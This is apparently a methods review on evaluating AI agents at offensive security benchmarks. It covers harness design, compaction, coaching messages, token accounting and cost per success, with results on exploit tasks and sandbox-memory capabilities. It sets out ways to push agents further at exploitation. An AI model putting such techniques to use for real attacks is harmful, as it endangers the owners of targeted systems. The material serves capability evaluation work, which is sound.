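Another team should be able to rebuild the setup from the report. De Moura and colleagues come fairly close. They give the version of vLLM, the types of graphics processor, the temperature and the output limits, and they explain that they used each vendor's official quantized files, mostly FP8, with INT4 for three Kimi models. A full record for a security evaluation would include:

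- the exact version of the weights, the number of bits, the quantization method, and who made the quantized copy
- the precision of the activations and of the KV cache
- the serving software and its version, the chat template and the tool-call parser
- for a hosted model, the provider, the dates, and whether requests could go to a fallback
- the temperature, top-p, context length, output limit and reasoning level, and whether the model saw its earlier reasoning
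- the checks made on the setup, with the scores obtained next to the published ones

The report should also count malformed tool calls, provider errors, replies cut off by a limit, and tokens used per attempt. Jang and colleagues recommend reporting error rates alongside final scores, and Lian and colleagues recommend reporting reasoning tokens alongside them. Evaluators already have both in their logs.

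An evaluator who uses a 4-bit model should also run some of the same security tasks at 8 or 16 bits, if the hardware allows, and compare the errors per step. Twenty long runs give just twenty final scores, enough to reveal only a very large difference, but they contain thousands of tool calls to check for errors.

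## The agent program around the model: tools, memory and stopping

The choice of harness can change a score by more than the few points that papers often report as progress between models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites one case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

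### The ReAct loop

Many security evaluations use a simple design called ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), often the version built into Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. CAISI used that version for most of its agent tests of GLM-5.2. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a page of the Inspect documentation, describes the same cycle of reasoning, command and result as in the Cybench run. Inspect's default prompt tells the model to reason before it acts and to explain how each tool call fits its plan. By default, the model sees the whole history, not just the last three rounds. The loop repeats until the model calls a "submit" tool with its answer or the run reaches a limit.

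Simpler versions of the loop end when a reply contains no tool call. This can end a run too early, because models sometimes write that they will run a command but don't issue it. With a submit tool, the harness can treat such a reply as an oversight and ask the model to continue. UK AISI recommends ReAct as the baseline for judging more complex agents, and says it is surprisingly difficult to hand-tune a more complex agent that does better across a varied set of tasks.

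Some models make far more tool calls than others. On Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues recorded an average of 20.6 tool calls per attempt for GPT-5.5 and 144.7 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. The rules for memory and stopping probably matter more for a model that works in many small steps, because they can apply more often during each run.

### Tools and submission rules

For Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues gave every model a shell, Python and the submit tool. For the Splunk investigation, they added tools for searching the logs and a few outside services, and allowed at most five web searches and three VirusTotal lookups per question. ExploitBench has six tools. One returns the task, one runs shell commands, three handle files and one grades a submission.

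Tool limits also affect what an agent can do. Lee and Brumley cut command output to 2,000 characters and stopped any command after 60 seconds. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 180 seconds on their software and mathematics tasks. An agent running a two-minute command would get its result with the 180-second limit but an error with the 60-second limit.

Submission rules vary even more. Inspect allows one answer by default, Kassianik and colleagues allowed three on Cybench, and McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999. McFadyen and colleagues also tested two feedback conditions, one in which the harness showed the model whether its answer was right and one in which it confirmed only that the answer was saved. A second model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row.

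They measured the effect of resubmission on five benchmarks, none of them about security. Allowing more answers raised the share of tasks solved by between 6.4 percentage points (on FrontierMath) and 17.3 (on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, is the closest to security work. The gain there was 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

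In those figures, a run counts as successful if any of its answers was correct. Without feedback, a user wouldn't know which answer to trust, and McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can usually see whether an exploit has worked. It is much less realistic for an analyst writing a detection rule, because nobody tells the analyst which attacks the rule has missed.

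### Compaction

Each step adds to the history, so a long run eventually fills the context window. Inspect then ends the run by default. An evaluator can instead turn on compaction, and UK AISI's *Compaction* describes several kinds. In summary compaction, a model writes a summary that replaces the conversation, while the system prompt and the original task stay in place. Edit compaction deletes old reasoning first and then old tool results, keeping the three most recent results by default. Trim compaction drops the oldest messages and keeps 80% of the conversation.

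Evaluators also choose when compaction starts. Inspect's default is 90% of the window, which Kassianik and colleagues used, and a code example in its documentation sets 80%. McFadyen and colleagues used a fixed 130,000 tokens for every model, about 65% of the smallest window in their study. A percentage favors models with large windows. At 90%, a model with a 200,000-token window can use 180,000 tokens before its first summary, and one with a million-token window can use 900,000. A fixed number starts compaction at the same point for both models but gives up most of the benefit of the larger window.

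Inspect can also use the wrong context window size for an open-weight model. It looks the size up in a built-in database and, if the model is missing, prints a warning and assumes 128,000 tokens. At the default setting, compaction would then start at 115,200 tokens, even for a model that accepts a million. An evaluator who missed the warning would be testing that model with a small fraction of its context window. CAISI's description of its GLM-5.2 setup gives the agent and the budgets but no compaction setting.

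With Inspect's default summary prompt, the model is asked for an overview of the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and any context worth preserving. The model loses whatever the summary omits, such as a memory address, a password or the exact wording of an error. Files on the test machine survive, so an agent can reread any notes it saved there. Inspect has a memory tool for saving notes and can warn the model to save important details before compaction. A summary can also preserve a mistaken conclusion, such as that an approach is hopeless, without the evidence that led the model to it.

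Closed and open-weight models may not get the same kind of compaction, even in the same harness. Kassianik and colleagues used Inspect's automatic setting, which uses the provider's compaction service where one is available and summaries otherwise. UK AISI lists such services only for OpenAI and Anthropic. Any advantage from the service therefore counts as part of the closed model's score in a comparison with an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes the result as encrypted and not meant for people to interpret, so evaluators can't inspect it as they could an ordinary plain-text summary.

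### Messages that tell a model to continue

Agents often stop with much of their budget left. When a reply contains no tool call, Inspect by default sends a message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement, or to submit if it has finished. The original ExploitBench harness ends the run instead.

Lee and Brumley noticed that some models stopped early and added a second version of the test with adaptive coaching (AutoNudge). If the model goes 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, the harness prompts it to submit what it has. At 75% of the turn limit, the harness reports how many turns remain and prompts the model to focus on the best result it can still reach. If the model stops calling tools, the harness prompts it to continue.

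The effect of coaching depended on the model. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained controlled access to memory inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, up from 13, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 did so on 3, up from 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, but its coached runs also had about three times as many API failures, which ended runs early, so the coaching messages may not have caused the drop. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 16 bugs with coaching, down from 18, while its average cost per run rose from $204 to $299.

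Lee and Brumley leave coaching out of their main results because it mixes a model's skill with its readiness to follow instructions. CAISI turned on AutoNudge, which coaches the model with a fixed message, when it tested GLM-5.2 and the closed models using a version of Inspect's ReAct agent adjusted to match the public ExploitBench. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable. CAISI's choice is better for estimating what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker can easily send such a message.

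### What agents achieve after they stop

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* measures how much progress agents make if the harness keeps them going. It tests two open-weight models with million-token context windows, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. A run could last up to 2,000 turns (replies from the model), compared with 300 in the original benchmark. The main score is the number of capability flags earned out of 16, with full code execution counting as all 16.

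The team first ran the original harness, which it calls ReAct and which ends a run the first time the model stops. ExploitBench's prompt includes an instruction not to give up, yet 119 of DeepSeek's 123 runs and 114 of MiMo's 123 ended because the model stopped. None of the 246 runs reached the 2,000-turn limit.

Each time the model stops, a second harness, ReSum, sends a fixed message asking it to keep working. When the history reaches 850,000 tokens, the model writes a summary with five sections: verified findings, the state of the environment and files, capabilities achieved, failed attempts, and remaining gaps with next steps. It then starts again from the task and the summary, with its files intact. With ReSum, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 flags to 4.90, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39.

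Separate runs of the two harnesses can differ by chance, so the team also examined the ReSum runs on their own. Of the 116 DeepSeek runs that continued after a first stop, 53 yielded at least one more flag.

The gains faded quickly, however. DeepSeek earned an average of 1.57 flags between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, when about 42% of its replies were further stops. The team defined a "stop burst" as at least four stops in the last 20 replies. In 96% of cases, DeepSeek earned no more flags between the first burst in a context and the next compaction or the end of the run.

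The summaries may have contributed. In 82.9% of DeepSeek's runs and 49.4% of MiMo's, at least one summary described a particular capability, such as reading memory outside the sandbox, as impossible. The team used GPT-6.1 Terra to find these claims, and two researchers who checked a sample of 50 summaries rated 92% of the labels correct. When DeepSeek restarted from a summary with such a claim, it stopped again after 66 turns on average, compared with 116 when the summary had none. In 43 cases for DeepSeek and 18 for MiMo, the model later achieved the capability it had described as impossible.

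The team also found that DeepSeek achieved a capability in 10.6% of runs after declaring it impossible, and in 21.8% of runs with no such verdict. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts only successes after the verdict in the first group, but successes at any time in the second. Runs that are going badly are also more likely to produce pessimistic summaries. The team acknowledges it has not shown that the verdicts cause the lack of progress.

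The team then built a third harness, SCoRe, which changes ReSum in two ways. It compacts the history whenever a stop burst occurs, as well as at 850,000 tokens. It also instructs the model to put any claim that something is impossible in a separate section for unproven conclusions, worded as something it has not yet found a way to do. The team compared SCoRe with five other harnesses on the 21 tasks where Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution. The table gives DeepSeek's results.

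| Harness | Treatment of stopping and memory | Average flags | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Ends the run at the first stop | 3.51 | $0.21 |
| ACM | Continues; the model can compact its history and look up old messages | 4.17 | $2.57 |
| Forgetting | Continues; clears the history without a summary and keeps only code that earned flags | 5.17 | $3.24 |
| Context folding | Continues; the model can hand subtasks to branches that return summaries | 5.89 | $3.54 |
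| ReSum | Continues; summarises at 850,000 tokens | 5.95 | $3.36 |
| SCoRe | Continues; also summarises at stop bursts and marks verdicts as unproven | 6.65 | $2.82 |

Every harness that kept the model going did better than ReAct. Forgetting achieved about two-thirds of ReSum's improvement without any summary. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from simply continuing.

SCoRe's lead over ReSum is less certain. Scores varied by about three flags from task to task, so a gap of 0.7 over 21 tasks is fairly small. However, SCoRe also scored higher on most individual tasks and on the full set of 41. Most of its benefit seems to come from compacting at stop bursts. A version that only reworded the verdicts scored 5.32, lower than plain ReSum. SCoRe also needed a long context. When the team lowered the token trigger from 850,000 to 250,000, SCoRe scored 5.49 and ReSum 5.68. ReSum then compacted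 17 times per run instead of 3.5, and the team suspects that the agents lost useful information each time.

MiMo improved even more, from 4.10 flags with ReAct to 7.62 with SCoRe. It achieved full code execution on 5 of the 21 tasks with SCoRe and none with ReAct. When three runs per task were pooled, MiMo earned 67.0% of the flags with SCoRe and 32.4% with ReAct. The paper compares these results with 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 91.1% for Mythos Preview, which it calculated from Lee and Brumley's coached runs.

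That doesn't make MiMo better than GPT-5.5 at exploitation. MiMo had 2,000 turns and a harness designed for this kind of task, while GPT-5.5 had 300 turns and no compaction. GPT-5.5 might have gained just as much from SCoRe, but the team did not test that. The team tested both models on only one kind of target, the V8 engine, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other security work.

### One common harness or one for each model

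An evaluator comparing an open-weight model with a closed one can run both in the same harness or give each the harness that suits it best.

A common harness gives every model the same prompts, tools and stopping rules, so no model gains an advantage from extra work on its software. It also makes the evaluation easier for others to repeat and is easier to reuse as new models appear. McFadyen and colleagues chose a single, simple harness for these reasons, and describe their results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

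Some evidence suggests that the choice of agent program, or harness, hardly affects how models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness and in the open-source OpenCode. The three models ranked in the same order in every case. Each model's best score from three runs differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses on the study's scale. Average scores varied more, and Kimi's was 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code.

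Other studies found larger effects. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on general office and computer tasks. For nine models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points, but for a Qwen model it was 39.2. An evaluator who ran every model in the same harness, and chose one that suited the Qwen model poorly, would have badly underestimated it. On a coding benchmark described in *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the choice of model (29.4 points).

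Tuning the harness to each model gives a better estimate of what a determined user could achieve, because such a user would tune it too. It can also save money. When Lee and Brumley switched GPT-5.5 from their standard harness to OpenAI's Codex program, the number of bugs on which it gained controlled memory access rose from 13 to 20, and the cost per run fell from $51 to $10. GPT-5.5 also achieved full code execution on one bug, which it had not done in the standard harness.

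A score from a tuned harness measures the engineers' work as well as the model. A large company may have spent years on a harness for its own model, while an open-weight model may have only a quick adaptation of someone else's harness. Even connecting a harness to a benchmark takes skill. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Tuning also has no natural stopping point, and an evaluator who tunes on the test tasks will get inflated scores.

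Evaluators can run each model in both a common harness and one tuned for that model, which lets them compare the models under equal conditions and also compare the best available systems. The difference between a model's two scores shows how much the common harness limited its performance. For a fair comparison, the tuning should take the same amount of work for each model and use tasks that are not in the test.

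The design still leaves one ambiguity. If a model improves in its tuned harness, that harness may suit the model especially well, or it may be better for every model. To find out, the evaluator has to run each model in the other's harness too. Four scores from *Harness-Bench* show what this can reveal:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.7 | 70.3 |

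Luna leads GLM-5.3 by 0.8 points in Claude Code, but GLM-5.3 leads by 3.4 in OpenCode. Changing the harness therefore shifts the gap between the models by 4.2 points and reverses their order, even though the two harnesses have similar average scores (69.1 and 68.6).

Some of that shift could be chance, since scores also change when an evaluator reruns the same model in the same harness. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, earlier studies had not checked whether changing the harness affected scores more than a rerun did. The paper made that comparison and found real effects for particular pairs of model and harness, but their direction varied between models, so a harness that helps DeepSeek may not help Kimi.

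*When Agents Fail* (2026) has one of the most thorough designs. It combines three models with four harnesses and repeats every task four times, for 35,472 planned attempts. It also includes GPT-5.5 in Codex and DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness as reference points. Few security teams could afford that many long runs, but most could run two harnesses with several repetitions.

Lee and Brumley's experiment is the closest security research has come to this. But they ran the developer's own agent program only with GPT-5.5, so we can't tell from their results whether an open-weight model would have gained as much from an agent program built for it.

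## What counts as a token, and what a run costs

AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at The Last Ones, while CAISI allows 1 million for one attempt at a capture-the-flag challenge. Most of that hundredfold difference arises because AISI counts a token again every time the model re-reads it, while CAISI gives re-read tokens very little weight. If both counted tokens the same way, AISI's limit would be only about three times CAISI's for a typical long run.

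### Why an agent reads the same text many times

A language model keeps no memory between calls. Each time an agent needs its next command, the harness resends the history, including the instructions, the model's earlier replies and the tool results. Suppose each call adds 2,000 tokens to that history. The hundredth call processes about 200,000 tokens, and the first hundred calls process about 10 million in total. This total grows with the square of the number of calls. It reaches 100 million after 316 calls, when the history contains about 630,000 tokens of distinct text.

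Re-reading takes little compute because the server can reuse the KV cache from earlier calls and process only what the last step added. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), providers therefore charge much less for cached input than for fresh input, and they charge the most for output because the model has to generate it one token at a time. The bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also includes a charge for writing text to the cache.

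The cache covers the prompt only up to the first change. If the harness deletes an old tool result, the server has to process everything after it again. The formula in *Context Has a Price* (2026) shows what this does to the bill:

cost = *U* + *cC* + *pO*

Here *U*, *C* and *O* are the uncached input, cached input and output tokens, summed over all calls. The prices *c* and *p* are relative to uncached input. Suppose cached input costs a tenth as much as uncached input, and the harness deletes 20,000 tokens from the start of a 100,000-token prompt. The next call costs 80,000 units instead of 10,000, and each later call saves 2,000, so the deletion takes another 35 calls to pay for itself.

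### Three ways to count one run

AISI counts total tokens. So do McFadyen and colleagues, who include reasoning tokens but leave out those used by the models that grade answers.

CAISI calculates weighted tokens by adding 100% of output tokens, 23% of unique input tokens and 2% of total input tokens. A new input token belongs to both input categories, so it counts as 0.25 the first time the model reads it and 0.02 each time after that. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can build cheap programs for large, repetitive jobs. They count an uncached input token as 1, a cached one as 0.1 and an output token as 2, and they limit each run to 5 million of these units and 10 hours.

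To compare the methods, take a run of 400 calls. On each call the model reads 100,000 tokens on average, writes 1,000 and gets back 1,000 tokens of new tool output. The harness compacts the history whenever it nears 200,000 tokens, which keeps the average at 100,000. The model therefore reads 40 million tokens and writes 400,000, for a total of 40.4 million. In CAISI's weighted tokens, the run comes to

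400,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 40,000,000 = 1,292,000

The model's replies are also part of the input to the next call. If they count as unique input, the middle term doubles and the result is 1,384,000. CAISI's short definition allows either way of counting. The table leaves out the initial prompt, the summaries and any cache failures.

| Method | Output | New input | Re-read input | Example run |
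|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40.4 million |
| CAISI | 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.29–1.38 million |
| Sonthalia and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.2–5.5 million |

This run would use 40% of AISI's 100 million total tokens, but CAISI's limit of 1 million would stop it after about 300 calls. A similar run that used all 100 million would use 3.2 to 3.4 million tokens by CAISI's count.

The conversion between total and weighted tokens depends on the length of the context. At an average context of 100,000 tokens, a budget of 100 million total tokens and one of 3.2 million weighted tokens each allow about 990 calls. At an average of 400,000, which a model with a million-token window could easily reach, the total-token budget allows 249 calls and the weighted one 347. A harness that lets a model fill a large window before compacting therefore uses up the budget much faster, especially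 when re-read tokens count in full.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) defend counting cached input in full. They tracked the best solution agents had found at each point in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. They argue that total and uncached tokens eventually grow in proportion, because the context window limits how much an agent can read at each step. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every budget by the same number moves a curve sideways without changing its shape.

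That argument works well for the shape of one agent's curve late in a long run, but less well for comparing agents, because the multiplier differs between them. The agent in the example run uses about 50 total tokens for each token of new text. An agent with an average context of 400,000 tokens would use about 200. Switching from total to uncached tokens would divide the first agent's budget by 50 and the second's by 200, which could reverse their order at a given budget.

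The amount of text in a token varies between models because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. BestHub's *Can a $10 Million Inference Budget Uncover AI’s Real Upper Limit?* lists this among the drawbacks of token budgets. If a log file came to 10,000 tokens for one model and 12,000 for another, the second would use up its budget 20% faster while reading the same evidence. The difference may be larger for the memory addresses and encoded data that security agents often read, since these look little like ordinary prose. An evaluator can measure the difference by running both tokenizers on the same saved transcripts.

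### Turns, messages and hours

Some evaluators limit something other than tokens. On ExploitBench, CAISI allows the model 300 messages. This favors models that do a lot in each message, for example by writing a long script instead of trying one command at a time.

McFadyen and colleagues converted other evaluators' limits into tokens by checking how many tokens their own runs had used by the point where each limit would have applied. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, 50 turns came to about 473,000 total tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns took 34 times as many tokens, as expected if the model re-reads a longer history on later turns. On Terminal-Bench, 3.3 hours came to about 7.3 million tokens. That figure depends on the speed of the provider's servers, so it may not hold for an open-weight model on other hardware.

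Evaluations often report no budget to convert. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources, including benchmark papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. They found no token budget in 69% of them, no time limit in 77% and no cost cap in 93%. Some of those evaluations may have had no such limit, but a reader can't tell whether a limit was absent or just not reported.

A message limit can also keep an agent from spending its full budget. Kassianik and colleagues set both a dollar cap and a limit of 250 messages on the Splunk investigation. When they doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, which they cite as evidence that extra spending does little for defensive work. However, the number of attempts that hit the message limit rose from 8 to 14 out of 93, so the agent couldn't always use the extra money. They acknowledge that the message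 limit may have lowered the scores of models that make many calls.

### From tokens to dollars

AISI estimates that a 100-million-token range run costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. On the same basis, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Most runs cost less than the token limit would allow, because many end early. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

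DeepSeek's figure is so low mainly because of its price for cached input. In May 2026, CAISI published these list prices per million tokens:

| Model | Uncached input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

At these prices, the 400-call example would cost about $2.66 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $5.07 with GPT-5.4 mini. If caching failed completely, it would cost $71 with DeepSeek and $32 with GPT-5.4 mini, so which model is cheaper depends on whether the cache works. Kassianik and colleagues found that most calls through OpenRouter used the cache to some extent, but the share of misses varied between runs. They sent requests to one main provider partly because switching providers means starting with an empty cache.

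Weighted tokens are also a rough guide to these prices. CAISI's method counts a re-read token as one-fiftieth of an output token, and Sonthalia and colleagues count it as one-twentieth. A re-read token costs one-sixtieth as much as an output token with GPT-5.4 mini and one-240th as much with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Prices can change quickly. At the prices in the table, 100 million tokens would cost at least $1.45 with DeepSeek, even if they all came from the cache. AISI's estimate of $1.19 must therefore be based on a lower price than the one CAISI had listed about two months earlier. Readers can recalculate the cost later if the evaluator publishes the number of fresh, cached and output tokens.

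A list price also doesn't show what it costs to run an open-weight model oneself. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* explains that a provider's price per token depends on its hardware and on trade-offs in how it serves the model, such as how many requests it processes at once. Someone who rents a server pays by the hour, whether or not it is busy. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and generates 50 tokens per second for each run. The 400,000 output tokens in the example would take 2.2 hours and cost $44 if nothing else used the server. If 20 such runs shared it at the same speed, each would cost $2.20.

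A security team that hosts a model privately to protect its data may therefore pay far more per run than it would at the developer's price, unless it has enough work to keep the server busy. Neither institute's figures show that cost. AISI used other providers for the open-weight models and warns that real computing costs may vary. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented servers but used DeepSeek's list prices in its comparison.

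### Cost per success

Even when each attempt is cheap, each success can be expensive if few attempts succeed. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If an attempt costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, this is *c*/*p*. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) had earlier proposed a similar measure for language models in general, based on the economics of production.

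In an example from Irregular, a model succeeded on 1.7% of attempts at a cryptography challenge. Each attempt cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost $224. On a harder challenge, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a recently disclosed flaw, the model succeeded on 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. Many attackers could afford either amount. Successful attempts at the harder challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because a run stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed run can continue to the limit. Counting only successful runs would therefore understate the cost per success by a factor of more than 100.

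These estimates can be very uncertain. A success rate of 4.16% would match one success in 24 attempts, and a second success would have halved the cost per success to about $480. The cost of a single run also varies. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a 1.34-fold spread in token use between runs with identical instructions on coding tasks, and it cites earlier work in which two such runs differed by a factor of 30. With no successes, cost per success is undefined, and Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up. Failure to solve a task after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a model's limits than failure after spending $2.

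Cost per success usually falls and then rises as the budget for each attempt grows. Of ten hypothetical attempts at a task, two would succeed after $2 each, three after $4 each and one after $12, and the other four would never succeed.

| Cap per attempt | Total spent | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10 | 0 | – |
| $2 | $20 | 2 | $10.00 |
| $4 | $36 | 5 | $7.20 |
| $12 | $76 | 6 | $12.67 |

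Every attempt ends too early with a $1 cap, and most of the extra money under a $12 cap goes to attempts that will fail anyway. AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult challenges. AISI suggests using the curve's lowest point to choose a budget that captures a model's capability without overspending. That works for someone who wants successes as cheaply as possible. But in the example, a $4 cap would miss a success that the model was capable of, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should set a cap above the lowest point.

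Cost per success is also less useful when failure has consequences. Irregular designed it for attackers who have many possible targets and can keep trying. An attacker targeting one well-monitored system may get only a few attempts before the defenders notice, and would care more about the success rate.

### A study with dollar caps

In Kassianik and colleagues' study, Inspect stopped any attempt that went over its spending cap, and the attempt counted as a failure. The agents had no information about the cap. On Cybench, only the model's tokens cost money, and for open-weight models the team used the average price of three providers.

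The table shows some of their Cybench results. The last column divides the total cost by the number of successful attempts.

| Model | Cap | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | $40.66 | $0.44 |
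| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | $64.58 | $1.29 |

The paper's own figures are three times as high, for example $1.16 for GPT-5.5, and $1.45 and $1.03 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. They appear to be the cost of all three passes through the benchmark divided by the number of challenges solved in an average pass. DeepSeek V4 Pro's total of $64.58 can't be the cost of one pass, because 39 attempts capped at $0.75 each would cost less than $30. The models rank the same either way, but anyone comparing the published figures with Irregular's would be off by a factor of three.

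The two rows for DeepSeek V4 Flash come from the same attempts. For the $0.80 cap, the team went back through the records and counted an attempt as failed once its spending passed that amount. The larger cap added about 12 successes for $18.45, or $1.53 each, more than four times the average cost at the lower cap. An agent that knew it had only $0.80 might have worked differently, and rescoring old runs can't test for that.

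The lower cap cut Claude Opus 4.8's score from 74.4% to 55.6% in the run used for this comparison. GPT-5.5's score fell only from 94.0% to 91.5%, because GPT-5.5 solved most challenges for less than $0.80. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran only under its low cap, so its score in the table is weak evidence of how it would have done with $2.10.

The model with the lowest cost per success isn't always useful. In the study, that model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved only 9.4% of challenges. It refused most of the others, and a refusal costs almost nothing.

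DeepSeek V4 Flash has cheaper tokens than Claude Opus 4.8, but it cost more to run on the Splunk investigation. DeepSeek scored 73.0% for $43.50, while Claude scored 93.9% for $28.80. DeepSeek made 4,450 tool calls and Claude made 603. Some tools also charged fees, from half a cent for a web search to $1.29 for a domain's ownership history, at the same prices for every model. The totals exclude the cost of running Splunk and of an analyst's time to check the answers. Including the analyst's time would probably widen Claude's advantage, because DeepSeek gave more wrong answers.

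### Matching models by tokens, dollars or time

Giving two models the same number of tokens shows how much each can do with a given amount of reading and writing. This suits studies of how models improve over time, because the result doesn't depend on prices. But a token from a small model counts the same as one from a model that needs far more computation, so a token limit favors large, expensive models that get a lot done in a few steps. Models that work by trial and error do worse under such a limit, even if each step costs almost nothing.

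Comparing models at equal spending shows what an attacker or a security team can get for its money, and it favors cheaper models. At AISI's prices, $85 pays for one full-length range run with Claude Opus 4.5 or about 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek had a 1% chance of completing the range on each run, 71 independent runs would give it a 51% chance of at least one success. If it lacked a skill that the range requires, all 71 would probably fail. GLM-5.2 has a much smaller price advantage, since $85 doesn't pay for two full-length runs. A buyer could also split the money between two cheap models.

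Time matters most to a defender who has to respond while an attack is under way. Giving each model equal time favors fast providers and work that several agents can do at once, and it can put an open-weight model at a disadvantage if the evaluator's own server is slow. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek R1* page calculates the time per task by dividing output tokens by the speed of the service. A security evaluator would also have to add the time spent waiting for tools, which could be most of the total if the agent is scanning a network or testing a program with millions of random inputs.

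Time is also the natural unit for comparing agents with people, who don't use tokens. Liu and colleagues used it to compare coding agents with contestants in programming competitions. The agents mostly stopped improving within a day, while the best contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. A comparison that ended after a few hours would have favored the agents.

An evaluator can measure runs in more than one unit. Kassianik and colleagues recorded tokens, cost and tool calls for every attempt, so they could plot the same runs against each. These plots are valid only up to the limit that ended the runs. A model stopped at $2.10 might have solved the task within a token limit it had not yet reached.

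### Costs on tasks that both models solve

AISI compared costs only on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

These costs reflect token use as well as price. Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 71 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro for a range run with the same number of tokens, but about 45 times as much for these shared tasks. If the mix of token types was similar, DeepSeek used roughly 1.6 times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.5 to solve them. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.2 used about a quarter fewer tokens than Claude Opus 4.6.

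It makes sense to compare models on tasks they all solved, because a stronger model also solves harder tasks, which take more work. Averaging each model's token use over everything it solved would make the stronger one look wasteful. When McFadyen and colleagues measured whether newer models use fewer tokens, they checked for this problem by repeating the analysis on tasks that all the models could solve. They found similar results on most benchmarks, including the security one.

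Comparing costs only on tasks that both models solve leaves out the weaker model's failures, which are often its most expensive attempts. Suppose a benchmark has five easy tasks and five hard ones, with a cap of $6 per attempt. A cheap model solves the easy tasks for $1 each and spends $6 failing at each hard one. An expensive model solves the easy tasks for $3 each and the hard ones for $5 each. On the five tasks both models solve, the cheap model costs a third as much. Over the whole benchmark, it spends $35 for five successes, or $7 per success, while the expensive model spends $40 for ten, or $4 per success.

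CAISI made its comparison the same way. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini after excluding American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek or cost significantly more per token. The price criterion could exclude a model that costs more per token but uses few tokens, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on the Splunk investigation.

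The shared-task figure suits a team that already knows both models can do its work. A team that can't predict which tasks a model will solve needs the cost per success over all the tasks, because it will pay for the failures too.

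## How measured success changes with the budget

A success rate depends on how long the evaluator lets each attempt run. A capability curve shows this by giving, for each budget *b*, the share of attempts *S*(*b*) that succeed within *b* tokens.

Evaluators don't need separate runs for each budget. They can run every attempt once with a large limit and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues build their curves this way:

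*S*(*b*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ · 1(*κ*ᵢ ≤ *b*)

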